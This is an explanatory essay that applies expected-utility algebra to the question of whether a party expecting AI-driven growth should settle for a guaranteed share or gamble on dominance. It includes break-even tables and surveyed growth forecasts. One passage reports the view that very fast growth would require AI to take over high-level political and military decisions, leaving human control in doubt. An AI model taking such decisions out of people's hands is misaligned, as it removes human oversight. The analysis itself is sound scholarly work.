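# How much growth makes a guaranteed share better than a gamble on dominance

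## The choice between a certain share and a gamble for everything

Advanced artificial intelligence may multiply the world's resources many times over by automating research and most physical labour. A state, company or coalition that expects such growth can settle with its rivals for a certain fraction of the enlarged total, or it can try to take nearly all of it and risk ending up with very little. The better choice depends on how much the total grows, the odds of winning, the share on offer, what a loser keeps, and how strongly the party dislikes risk. Economists have a standard method for comparing such options, and it needs little more than school algebra.

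The simplest case has two parties, A and B, who each hold half of everything today. If the total never changes, A can gain only what B loses, which economists call a zero-sum game. If the total grows, both can gain, and A would risk its half of a much larger total by fighting.

One argument for settling doesn't depend on growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that the United States and China could each promise, before either has built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), to share the benefits if it builds it first. They argue that both should want this deal because a guarantee of 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. They add that the deal must be made early and be binding, because a party that has already won no longer has a reason to share. Both options in their example average a fifth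 of the total, so any dislike of risk makes the guarantee better. The choice is harder when the gamble is better on average, as when a party is offered half but has a 70% chance of taking everything by fighting. Whether it should fight depends on how much it dislikes risk, and perhaps also on how much there will be to divide.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk in London, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the amount to divide matters a great deal. He set out the argument again in an August 2024 article with the same title. "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for an outcome in which at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that almost everybody would strongly prefer to the present.

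Drexler plots how much A holds on one axis and how much B holds on the other, so every way of dividing a fixed total is a point on a straight line. Moving along the line helps one party and hurts the other. Growth pushes the line outwards and opens up a region in which both hold more than they do today. He draws two cases, one in which the total grows by 50% and one in which it grows to a thousand times its present size, and considers two greedy outcomes in each. In one, A takes all of the gains and leaves B with exactly what it has now. In the other, A takes 90% of the new total. If today's total is 1 and each party starts with 0.5, they end up with the following amounts.

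| Division of the new total | 50% expansion: A / B | Thousandfold expansion: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.75 / 0.75 | 500 / 500 |
| A takes all the gains | 1 / 0.5 | 999.5 / 0.5 |
| A takes 90% of the total | 1.35 / 0.15 | 900 / 100 |

If A takes a 90% share, B ends up far poorer than today after the modest expansion, but with 200 times its present holdings after the thousandfold one. Drexler observes that the two greedy outcomes have "switched position", because taking 90% is the greedier demand when growth is small and taking all the gains is the greedier one when growth is large. The switch happens when the total reaches five times its present size, because a tenth of the new total then equals the half of today's total that B holds now. Drexler does not give this figure, but it follows from his set-up. It shows only how much growth is needed for B to receive 10% of the total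 without ending up poorer than today.

To measure A's temptation to be greedy, Drexler needs a way to value resources. He assumes, "for illustrative purposes", that their value, or utility, rises with the logarithm of the amount. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same. In an example from Drexler's 2024 article, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth exactly as much to a person as going from $100 million to $200 million.

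Drexler claims that, once the total is a thousand times larger, taking 90% instead of 50% adds little. If A's gain is measured by the natural logarithm of what it gets divided by the 0.5 it has now, then after a 50% expansion an equal split is worth 0.41 to A and a 90% share is worth 0.99, more than twice as much. After a thousandfold expansion, an equal split is worth 6.91 and a 90% share 7.50. The gap between the two shares is 0.59 in both cases, because it depends only on the ratio of 90 to 50. But in the thousandfold case, A gains so much from an equal split that the extra 0.59 is less than a tenth of its gain. This is why Drexler specifies that the difference becomes relatively small as seen from the initial position.

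Drexler also argued in the talk that "greed brings risk", because a party that reaches for 90% provokes a conflict that a more modest party would have avoided. Given that risk, he holds that the expected gain from trying to grab everything is negative, and that each party does best to aim for a division the others will find reasonably fair. In the article he names global destruction as one possible result of a conflict.

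He later argued, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), that no party should be confident of winning, because research is partly secret, rivals may have stolen more than anyone knows, and new weapons often perform unpredictably in war. His example of hidden knowledge is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into critical American infrastructure that went unnoticed for years until 2023. He also warns that if one side were clearly about to win, the other might resort to extreme measures, including nuclear ones. So the odds of a successful bid for dominance depend partly on how the side that expects to lose responds.

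These arguments make the gamble look unattractive, but they don't establish how unattractive it is, or when. Drexler offers diagrams but no threshold. His two cases lie very far apart and don't show whether a tripling of resources would be enough to favour a settlement, or whether it would take a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He also doesn't put a number on the chance of winning or on what a defeated party keeps. Both are needed to check whether his conclusion holds mathematically, especially as the gap of 0.59 between the two shares is the same at every level of growth. He does state some of the conditions. In a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the series of articles, he restricts the claim to logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains and a single large move rather than a series of small steps. In the 2024 article, he concedes that logarithmic utility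 describes real preferences imperfectly across very large differences in wealth.

How much growth is enough therefore remains to be calculated. The calculation needs a more general way of valuing resources than the logarithm alone.

### Utility, risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each level of resources, so that a party can rank risky options by their average value. The idea goes back to *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, for an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket's worth to each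 man depends on the use he can make of the money and not just on the average payout, because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man.

Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Risk aversion follows from it. If gaining a hundred ducats would help less than losing a hundred would hurt, an even bet of a hundred ducats is a bad one, although it loses nothing on average. A risk-averse party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, while a risk-neutral party cares only about the average.

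Bernoulli went further and assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Integrating this gives a logarithmic utility function. He recognized that a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom may want them more than a poorer man would, but he thought such exceptions were rare.

Under Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, utility falls without limit as resources approach zero, so no prize can make up for even a small chance of losing everything. He concluded that a man who stakes his whole fortune acts like a simpleton, however much he might win. In a gamble on total dominance, the amount a loser keeps can therefore matter as much to the decision as the size of the prize.

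Valuing a gamble requires its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a party considers exactly as good as the gamble. *Understanding Risk-Aversion through Utility Theory*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides (Rao, 2020), gives the standard definition, which is the sure amount whose utility equals the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair toss and ends with either 50 or 150. Under logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the square root of 50 × 150, or just under 87 ducats, so agreeing to the toss is as bad for him as losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who owns 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, the equivalent loss is a little over 6.

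The logarithm represents one degree of risk aversion among many. To allow for others, economists often use a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and u(c) = ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is the amount of resources, u(c) is its utility, and γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion coefficient, which sets how sharply the utility curve bends. (Rao subtracts 1 from c^(1−γ) before dividing, which shifts every utility by the same constant and changes no ranking.) An extra unit of resources is worth c^(−γ), so γ determines how much that value changes when a party's resources double. At γ = 0 the value stays the same, and the party is risk-neutral. At γ = 1, the logarithmic case, it falls to half, and at γ = 2 it falls to a quarter.

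Take a fair coin toss that pays 50 on tails and 100 on heads.

- At γ = 0 only the average counts, and the certainty equivalent is 75.
- At γ = 1 the two utilities are ln 50 = 3.912 and ln 100 = 4.605. They average 4.259, which is the logarithm of 70.7.
- At γ = 2 the formula reduces to −1/c. The utilities are −0.02 and −0.01, their average is −0.015, and the certainty equivalent is 66.7. The minus signs do no harm, since only the order of the values matters.

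A party with γ = 2 would thus accept a sure 67 in place of the toss, while a risk-neutral party would hold out for 75. These figures differ only modestly because the two outcomes are close together. If the coin paid 1 or 100, the certainty equivalents would be 50.5 at γ = 0, 10 at γ = 1 and about 2 at γ = 2. A bid for dominance in a greatly enlarged world is like this second toss, with a huge gap between winning and losing, so the choice of γ alone can determine whether the gamble or the guaranteed share is better.

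The word "relative" in the name refers to proportions. If both payoffs of the coin toss are multiplied by a million, each certainty equivalent is too. At γ = 1, it remains 70.7% of the larger payoff. This independence from scale makes the family convenient for very large growth, because one can count today's total as 1 and ignore units such as dollars or tonnes. It is also a strong assumption, because it implies that a party treats a risk to half its resources the same way whether it owns a house or a galaxy.

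### The choice in symbols

Five quantities describe the two options.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G | Growth multiple | Total future resources divided by total resources today |
| s | Guaranteed share | Fraction of total future resources that a party receives under a settlement |
| p | Win probability | Chance that the gamble on dominance succeeds |
| d | Winner's share | Fraction of total future resources that a successful gambler holds, after any losses from conflict |
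| ℓ | Loser's remainder | Amount a party has left if its gamble fails, in units of today's total |

A party that settles receives sG for certain. A party that gambles receives dG with probability p and ℓ with probability 1 − p. The settlement is the better choice when

u(sG) > p · u(dG) + (1 − p) · u(ℓ),

that is, when sG exceeds the certainty equivalent of the gamble. The loser's remainder is an amount, where s and d are fractions, because a defeated party may be left with something that does not grow along with the world: part of what it owned before, for instance, or almost nothing.

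In these terms, MacAskill and Moorhouse's example has s = 0.2, p = 0.2 and d = 1, and the loser gets nothing. Drexler's thousandfold case has G = 1,000, s = 0.5 and d = 0.9, so the guaranteed share is worth 500 and the winner gets 900. It does not specify p or ℓ.

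## Setting the payoffs: growth, the prize and what the loser keeps

To make the comparison, a party first has to decide what it is counting, then assign a number to each outcome: sG after a settlement, dG after a win and ℓ after a defeat.

### Consumption, income or wealth

The obvious measures of the payoffs are consumption per head, national income and total wealth. Consumption is the value of the goods and services people use up in a year. National income also includes investment, and wealth is a stock that pays for later consumption.

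Consumption is the safest measure for the payoffs, because economists usually define utility over consumption and infer many of their risk-aversion coefficients from changes in it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) both apply CRRA utility to consumption. A coefficient that fits consumption need not fit wealth. Someone whose investments lose half their value still has her wages, so her consumption falls by much less than half. She may therefore tolerate a percentage loss in wealth that she would find terrible in consumption.

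The choice of unit changes the answer only if the units grow at different rates. Income and consumption give the same G if consumption stays at the same fraction of income, but very fast growth could change that fraction. In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth after full automation comes from accumulating computers and robots, and the economy grows faster the more it saves. Suppose income rises 14-fold while consumption drops from 80% of income to 50%. Consumption then rises less than ninefold, and if the population also doubles, consumption per head rises little more than fourfold.

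Payoffs measured in resources leave out the appeal of power itself. Drexler concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for his argument. If a party wants control for its own sake, these figures will understate its incentive to gamble.

### Turning growth rates into multiples

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for T years ends up (1 + g)^T times its original size. It takes ln G / ln(1 + g) years to grow by a factor of G.

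| Annual growth | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 25 years | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 349 |
| 3.5% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 201 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 10.8 | 72.5 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 706 | 26.3 |

Drexler gives 3.5% as the typical rate of world growth in the past. His thousandfold expansion would take about two centuries at that rate, but only about 26 years at 30%. Because growth compounds, raising the rate from 10% to 30% makes the total 65 times larger after 25 years.

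The fivefold rise that leaves B no poorer with a 10% share takes a little over six years at 30% annual growth and 65 years at 2.5%, so a growth multiple is meaningful only with a stated time horizon.

### What forecasters expect from AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050, barely above the 2.4% of recent years. The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which economists gave a 14% chance. Even then, the median forecast for 2045–49 was 3.5% a year among economists and 5.3% among AI specialists.

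The economists' main reason was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to spread. They also cited ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Only 64 economists answered the growth question, and individual forecasts spanned wide ranges. The AI specialists' median 90th-percentile forecast for 2045–49 under rapid progress was 9.3% annual growth, which would multiply output by about nine if it held for 25 years.

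*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains why growth could be slow by modeling production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest-improving tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the model suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

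History gives the sceptics some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that American growth stayed at about 2% a year through 150 years of major inventions, including much cheaper computing. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Another 2025 estimate they cite, from the OECD, is that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Over ten years, that would raise output per worker by 4% to 14%.

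Models in which people no longer limit growth give much higher figures. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20% to 30% a year after full automation, because output would then grow about as fast as computing hardware has in the past. They assume that energy and other inputs keep up. They also argue that growth this fast requires AI to take over high-level decisions, including political and military ones. That casts some doubt on whether any human party would control the proceeds in the scenarios with the largest multiples. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year if nothing goes wrong.

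Even Jones and Tonetti's model has growth reaching 13% by 2040 in its fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). A steady climb from 2% to that rate over 15 years would roughly triple output. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) converts several older scenarios into growth rates for world GDP per head. It puts the trend since 1950 at 2.07% a year, which alone would make GDP per head 1.7 times as large by 2050. Its version of an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu adds only 0.12 percentage points to the trend. In a scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth climbs to 18% over 20 years, and in one from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner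 it reaches 30% in 2028.

The table converts these forecasts into multiples. It assumes that growth rates move steadily between the dates given, and that the American economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Multiple | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones–Tonetti paper, as reported by Coey | Output 4% higher by 2040 | 1.4 | 2025–2040 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, after Acemoglu | 2.19% | 1.7 | 2025–2050 |
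| Karger and colleagues, economists, overall | 2.5% | 1.9 | 2025–2050 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3% rising to 3.5% | 2.3 | 2025–2050 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI specialists, rapid AI progress | 3.7% rising to 5.3% | 3 | 2025–2050 |
| Jones, if nothing goes wrong | 10% | 11 | 25 years |
| O'Neill and colleagues, after Korinek and Suh | 2.07% rising to 18% | 15 | 2025–2050 |
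| O'Neill and colleagues, after Aschenbrenner | 30% from 2028 | 490 | 2025–2050 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 20% to 30% | 95 to 706 | 25 years from full automation |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because O'Neill and colleagues count world output per head and the survey covers total American output. But that difference is tiny compared with the gap between 2 and 700.

O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not. The survey casts doubt on this. Economists told to assume something close to it raised their forecast for mid-century growth by only one percentage point, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. The remaining gap may reflect the difference between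 automating "most" tasks and automating all of them. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those can slow everything else, and Growiec and Prettner's growth explosion requires fully automated production or research. The theory isn't settled, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and research, cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

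G is uncertain, so it is sensible to run the calculation with values from about 2, close to what most economists expect for 2050, up to several hundred. Drexler's thousandfold rise by 2050 would take growth of about 32% a year, starting now.

### What a defeated party has left

Growth models don't predict what a winner will do with its victory, so estimating what the loser keeps requires an assumption about the world after the contest.

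One option is that the loser keeps a fixed amount however much the world grows. If ℓ = 0.5, a loser that began with half of today's total ends up with what it has now. This assumes that the winner takes all the growth but respects existing property, and that the conflict destroys none of the loser's share. A lower fixed amount, such as a subsistence level, suits a winner that keeps the defeated population alive but does nothing more for it.

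The loser might instead keep a fraction of the enlarged total, as B does when A takes 90% in Drexler's example. That could happen if the loser still owned land or company shares that gained value as the world grew, if it could sell something the winner wanted, or if the winner were generous. Even 1% of a thousandfold total is 10, or 20 times the half that the loser started with. At G = 2, however, the same 1% is only 0.02. Since the remainder is now proportional to G, growth no longer affects which option is better under CRRA utility.

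In the worst case the loser keeps almost nothing, because the winner seizes everything or the war kills most of the losing side. Full automation makes this easier to imagine, because a winner that needs no foreign workers or customers gives up little by leaving the defeated with nothing.

It is tempting to enter this last case as ℓ = 0, but then the calculation breaks down. Logarithmic utility has no lower limit, and the same holds at every γ above 1. At γ = 2, for instance, utility is −1/c, which falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero. Minus infinity times any positive probability is still minus infinity, so one chance in a million of losing would make the gamble infinitely bad. A party would have to prefer a guaranteed billionth of the total to a 99.9999% chance of all of it. (When γ is below 1, the formula gives a utility of exactly zero at c = 0, and the problem doesn't arise.)

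A party with γ of 1 or more therefore has to choose a floor, the lowest payoff it will assign to defeat, and should state it. For a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 900, lowering the floor from 0.001 to 0.000001 halves the certainty equivalent at γ = 1, from about 229 to 115. At γ = 2, the same change cuts it from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the certainty equivalent stays at about ten times the floor whether the winner gets 900 or 9 million.

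Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, below which people die, and they assign zero utility to both death and living at that minimum. To use the minimum as a floor here, a party has to express it as a fraction of today's total. If subsistence costs a twentieth of today's average consumption, a party with half the world's people has a floor of 0.025. Someone who thinks the destruction of a country is much worse than its poverty would set the floor lower, and economic data can't resolve that disagreement.

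### What the winner gets, and when

The winner's share, d, depends on how much of the total survives the conflict and how much of that the winner can take. Drexler gives no figure for conflict losses, so the party has to estimate them. If fighting destroys 20% of what the world would have had and the winner takes 95% of the rest, then d = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Conflict also does damage by delaying growth, and the faster the growth, the more a party loses from the delay. If a conflict sets growth back by two years, the world is 5% poorer at any later date than it would have been if the growth rate is 2.5%, but 41% poorer if the rate is 30%.

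Errors in the winner's share, d, still matter less than errors in the loser's remainder, ℓ, if the party is fairly risk-averse. With γ = 2 and G = 1,000, halving d from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the utility of winning by about 0.001, while halving ℓ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the utility of losing by 2.

Finally, the payoffs have to account for how long growth takes. After ten years of 30% annual growth, consumption is 14 times today's level, but it was lower in each of the nine years before. Under logarithmic utility, the whole decade is worth as much as ten years at a constant 4.2 times today's level.

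Economists also usually give less weight to utility that arrives later. Jones multiplies it by 0.99 for each year of delay, and Growiec and Prettner try discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. If the settlement and both results of the gamble arrive on the same date, discounting multiplies all their utilities by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Discounting matters if a failed gamble ruins the loser at once while the growth is still years away. Under logarithmic utility, a thousandfold gain has a utility of 6.91 measured from today's level. If it arrives in 20 years, Jones's discount factor reduces that to 5.65, the same as an immediate 284-fold gain. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it is worth about the same as an immediate 13-fold gain.

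## Solving for the break-even growth, probability and share

A party should settle when the guaranteed share is worth at least as much to it as the gamble:

u(sG) ≥ p · u(dG) + (1 − p) · u(ℓ)

If the two sides are equal, both options are equally good. Solving that equation for G gives the growth above which a settlement is better. Solving it for p gives the chance of victory that would justify a fight, and solving it for s gives the smallest share worth accepting. Each takes only a few lines of algebra, provided the promised share is certain to arrive.

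### The break-even growth multiple

Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1) the condition becomes

ln(sG) ≥ p · ln(dG) + (1 − p) · ln ℓ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln s + ln G ≥ p · ln d + p · ln G + (1 − p) · ln ℓ

Collecting G and ℓ on the left gives

(1 − p) · (ln G − ln ℓ) ≥ p · ln d − ln s

Growth and the loser's remainder now appear only as ln G − ln ℓ, which is the logarithm of G/ℓ. Call this ratio R. It is the future total divided by what a defeated party keeps. Dividing by 1 − p and removing the logarithms leaves

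R ≥ (d^p / s)^(1/(1−p)) for γ = 1

Suppose a party can have half the total for certain or a 90% chance of all of it. The guaranteed half is at least as good as the gamble only if R is at least 2^10, or 1,024. If a loser keeps 0.5, the total has to grow 512-fold to reach that threshold.

For γ above 1, utility is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and 1 − γ is negative. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ removes the denominators and reverses the inequality:

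(sG)^(1−γ) ≤ p · (dG)^(1−γ) + (1 − p) · ℓ^(1−γ)

Dividing by G^(1−γ) turns the last term into (1 − p) · (ℓ/G)^(1−γ), which equals (1 − p) · R^(γ−1). Rearranging gives

R^(γ−1) ≥ (s^(1−γ) − p · d^(1−γ)) / (1 − p) for γ > 1

At γ = 2, this becomes R ≥ (1/s − p/d) / (1 − p). In the same example, R must be at least (2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 11, so 5.5-fold growth is enough.

For γ below 1, 1 − γ is positive and the inequality keeps its direction:

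R^(γ−1) ≤ (s^(1−γ) − p · d^(1−γ)) / (1 − p) for γ < 1

The exponent on R is now negative, so this still sets a minimum for R, but only if the right-hand side is positive. Otherwise, no amount of growth makes the settlement better.

The table gives the break-even growth multiple for a winner that takes everything (d = 1) and a loser that keeps 0.5.

| Guaranteed share | Win probability | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
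|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 891 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | never | 512 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | never | 6 × 10^29 | 50.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | never | 50 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | never | 1,077 | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | never | 5 × 10^9 | 45.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | never | 5 × 10^99 | 450.5 | 49.8 |

A risk-neutral party would never settle in any of these cases, because the gamble has the higher average at every level of growth.

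A party that is offered half but has a 70% chance of taking everything should settle once the total has grown fivefold, if its utility is logarithmic (γ = 1). At γ = 2, it should settle after little more than a doubling. The choice of γ matters far more if the party's chance of winning is 90%. In that case, an economy growing 30% a year reaches the break-even multiple in six and a half years for γ = 2 and almost 24 years for γ = 1. At 2.5% annual growth, it takes 69 years to reach the multiple for γ = 2.

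A 10% share needs much more growth to beat the gamble, partly because it is worth less than the loser's 0.5 until the total has grown fivefold. But at γ = 2 or 3, even a 10% share is better than a 90% chance of everything once the total has grown by a multiple well within the range of the faster growth forecasts.

Since only R matters, the break-even multiple is proportional to the loser's remainder. If a loser is left with a subsistence level of 0.025 instead of 0.5, every entry in the table shrinks by a factor of 20. The 512 becomes about 26, and the 5.5 becomes 0.275, which is below 1, so the settlement is better even with no growth.

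Conflict losses also lower the break-even multiple, especially near γ = 1. The logarithmic formula contains d raised to the power p/(1 − p), and this exponent is 9 when p = 0.9. If the winner ends up with 90% of the total, the multiple drops from 512 to 198. With 76%, as in the earlier example of a destructive war, it drops to 43. At γ = 2, the same losses lower it from 5.5 to 5 and 4.1, respectively.

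Setting d = 1 while the loser keeps 0.5 favors the gamble, because it assumes that a party would take everything if it won but would keep 0.5 if its rival won. If both would leave the loser 0.5, the winner gets G − 0.5. This matters for the small entries but hardly changes the large ones. With a 50% chance of winning, the gamble then has the same average payoff as an equal split, so any risk-averse party should settle at any G above 1.

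### Why the answer changes at γ = 1

The word "never" appears only in the γ = 0.5 column because enough growth will make any guaranteed share better than the gamble when γ is 1 or more and the loser's remainder is fixed. Under those conditions, the formulas give a finite break-even multiple for every positive share and every win probability below 1, although the multiple can be absurdly large. When γ is below 1, no amount of growth is enough for some combinations of share and win probability.

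Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of the total adds 0.69 to the value of the settlement but only p times 0.69 to the value of the gamble, because a loser gains nothing from the doubling. So the settlement slowly catches up, whatever share it offers. If p is 0.9, the settlement gains 0.069 on the gamble with each doubling, and a settlement offering half the total needs nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, to overtake it.

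When γ is above 1, no amount of resources can raise utility above a fixed ceiling. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, gives the example of a person with γ = 2, who prefers a sure $2 to an even chance of $1 or any larger sum, even a billion dollars. As the total grows, the utilities of a settlement and a victory both approach the ceiling and the difference between them shrinks, while a defeat remains as bad as before.

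When γ is below 1, there is no ceiling, and utility at zero is finite. As the total grows, the loser's remainder becomes negligible compared with the other payoffs, and the choice comes down to s^(1−γ) against p · d^(1−γ). Neither depends on G. The settlement can win only if

s > p^(1/(1−γ)) · d

At γ = 0.5, the guaranteed share has to exceed p² times the winner's share. If the chance of winning, p, is 70%, the minimum is 0.49, so an offer of half is just enough, but it becomes the better option only once growth reaches 891-fold. If the chance is 90%, the minimum is 0.81, and the gamble is better than an offer of half at any level of growth.

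The same condition can be turned round to find how risk-averse a party must be for growth ever to persuade it:

γ > 1 − ln p / ln(s/d)

For a guaranteed half to be better than a gamble on everything, γ has to exceed 0.49 if the chance of winning is 70%, 0.85 if it is 90% and 0.986 if it is 99%. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) study a much smaller decision, in a game where a group of AI models can pay to prevent a catastrophe that might destroy all their savings. A player can pay its fair share and keep 20 units for certain, or pay nothing and keep 40 units if the catastrophe doesn't happen. When the chance of catastrophe is 10%, they calculate that a player needs a γ of at least 0.85 to prefer paying, the same threshold as for a 90% chance of winning everything.

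γ = 1 is therefore not a cliff. For a choice between half and a 90% chance of everything, with ℓ = 0.5, the break-even multiple is about 32,000 at γ = 0.9, 512 at γ = 1, 112 at γ = 1.1 and 13 at γ = 1.5. It falls smoothly but extremely fast, so an error of 0.1 in the coefficient can matter more than a disagreement between growth forecasters.

When γ is low, a huge prize is tempting even if the chance of winning is very small. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, imagines a 1% chance of owning all the world's wealth, which he puts at $1,000 trillion, and a 99% chance of having $1. At γ = 0.5 this gamble is as good as a sure $100 billion. The formula above gives the same answer, since 0.01² is one ten-thousandth, and one ten-thousandth of $1,000 trillion is $100 billion. The gamble is worth $10 million at γ = 0.75 and $100,000 at γ = 0.8. Levy thinks almost nobody would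 turn down a sure $10 million for such a gamble, and he treats this as evidence against values of γ below 0.75.

### The break-even probability

A party may have a better idea of how much growth to expect than of its chances in a conflict. It can then ask how likely victory would have to be. At the break-even point

u(sG) = p · u(dG) + u(ℓ) − p · u(ℓ)

Moving u(ℓ) to the left gives

u(sG) − u(ℓ) = p · (u(dG) − u(ℓ))

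and so

p* = (u(sG) − u(ℓ)) / (u(dG) − u(ℓ))

A party should gamble only if its chance of winning exceeds the break-even probability, p*. If defeat has utility 0 and dominance has utility 1, p* equals the utility of the settlement.

Wakker explains that health researchers use this equation to measure quality of life. They ask people to choose between a certain number of healthy years and a gamble between a full healthy life and immediate death. The utility of the certain outcome is the chance of a full life at which a person finds the two options equally good. Many people refuse any risk of death, so researchers can't use their answers to measure how they value the years in between. Wakker recommends replacing immediate death with a less terrible outcome. Setting a minimum for what the loser keeps serves the same purpose in a gamble on dominance. *Risk Aversion Reversals (2026)*, a theoretical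 paper on inconsistent choices, likewise keeps all payoffs away from zero whenever it uses CRRA utility.

The table shows p* for an offer of half the total, again with d = 1 and ℓ = 0.5.

| Growth multiple | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.995 |
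| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.909 | 0.9995 |

Growth raises the bar in every column, but at γ = 0.5 p* can't exceed 0.71 however large the total becomes. Under logarithmic utility it does approach 1, though slowly. The chance of defeat that a party should tolerate is

1 − p* = ln(d/s) / ln(dG/ℓ)

so raising growth from a hundredfold to a thousandfold lowers it only from 13% to 9%. At γ = 2 the tolerable chance of defeat is 1/(2G − 1) with these payoffs, and the same increase in growth cuts it tenfold, from 0.5% to 0.05%. No military planner could estimate the odds of a war that precisely. For a party with γ = 2 that expects thousandfold growth, the case for settling hardly depends on how strong it thinks it is.

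### The break-even share

The smallest share worth accepting is the gamble's certainty equivalent divided by G. Under logarithmic utility the certainty equivalent is (dG)^p · ℓ^(1−p), so

s* = d^p / R^(1−p) for γ = 1

For any other γ, solving the earlier inequality for s gives

s* = (p · d^(1−γ) + (1 − p) · R^(γ−1))^(1/(1−γ))

For a party with a 90% chance of taking everything, and 0.5 if it loses, the break-even shares are as follows.

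| Growth multiple | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 87% | 77% | 63% |
| 10 | 85% | 74% | 34% | 16% |
| 100 | 82% | 59% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 47% | 0.5% | 0.16% |

At γ = 2 and thousandfold growth, this party should accept half a percent of the total in place of a nine-in-ten chance of all of it. That sounds extreme, but half a percent is 5, or ten times what the party owned to begin with. Above γ = 1 the certainty equivalent can never exceed

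ℓ / (1 − p)^(1/(γ−1))

With these numbers the limit is 5 at γ = 2 and about 1.6 at γ = 3. Once a settlement offers that much, a larger prize can't change the decision.

Levy finds this kind of limit as implausible as the opposite extreme. He calculates that someone with a γ above 1.15 would rather have a sure dollar than an even chance of having either one cent or all the world's wealth. The limit gives the same number, because 0.01 / 0.5^(1/(γ−1)) falls below 1 once γ exceeds 1.15. But a loser left with one cent is much worse off than one that keeps half of today's world, and a high γ produces its strangest choices when what the loser keeps is close to zero.

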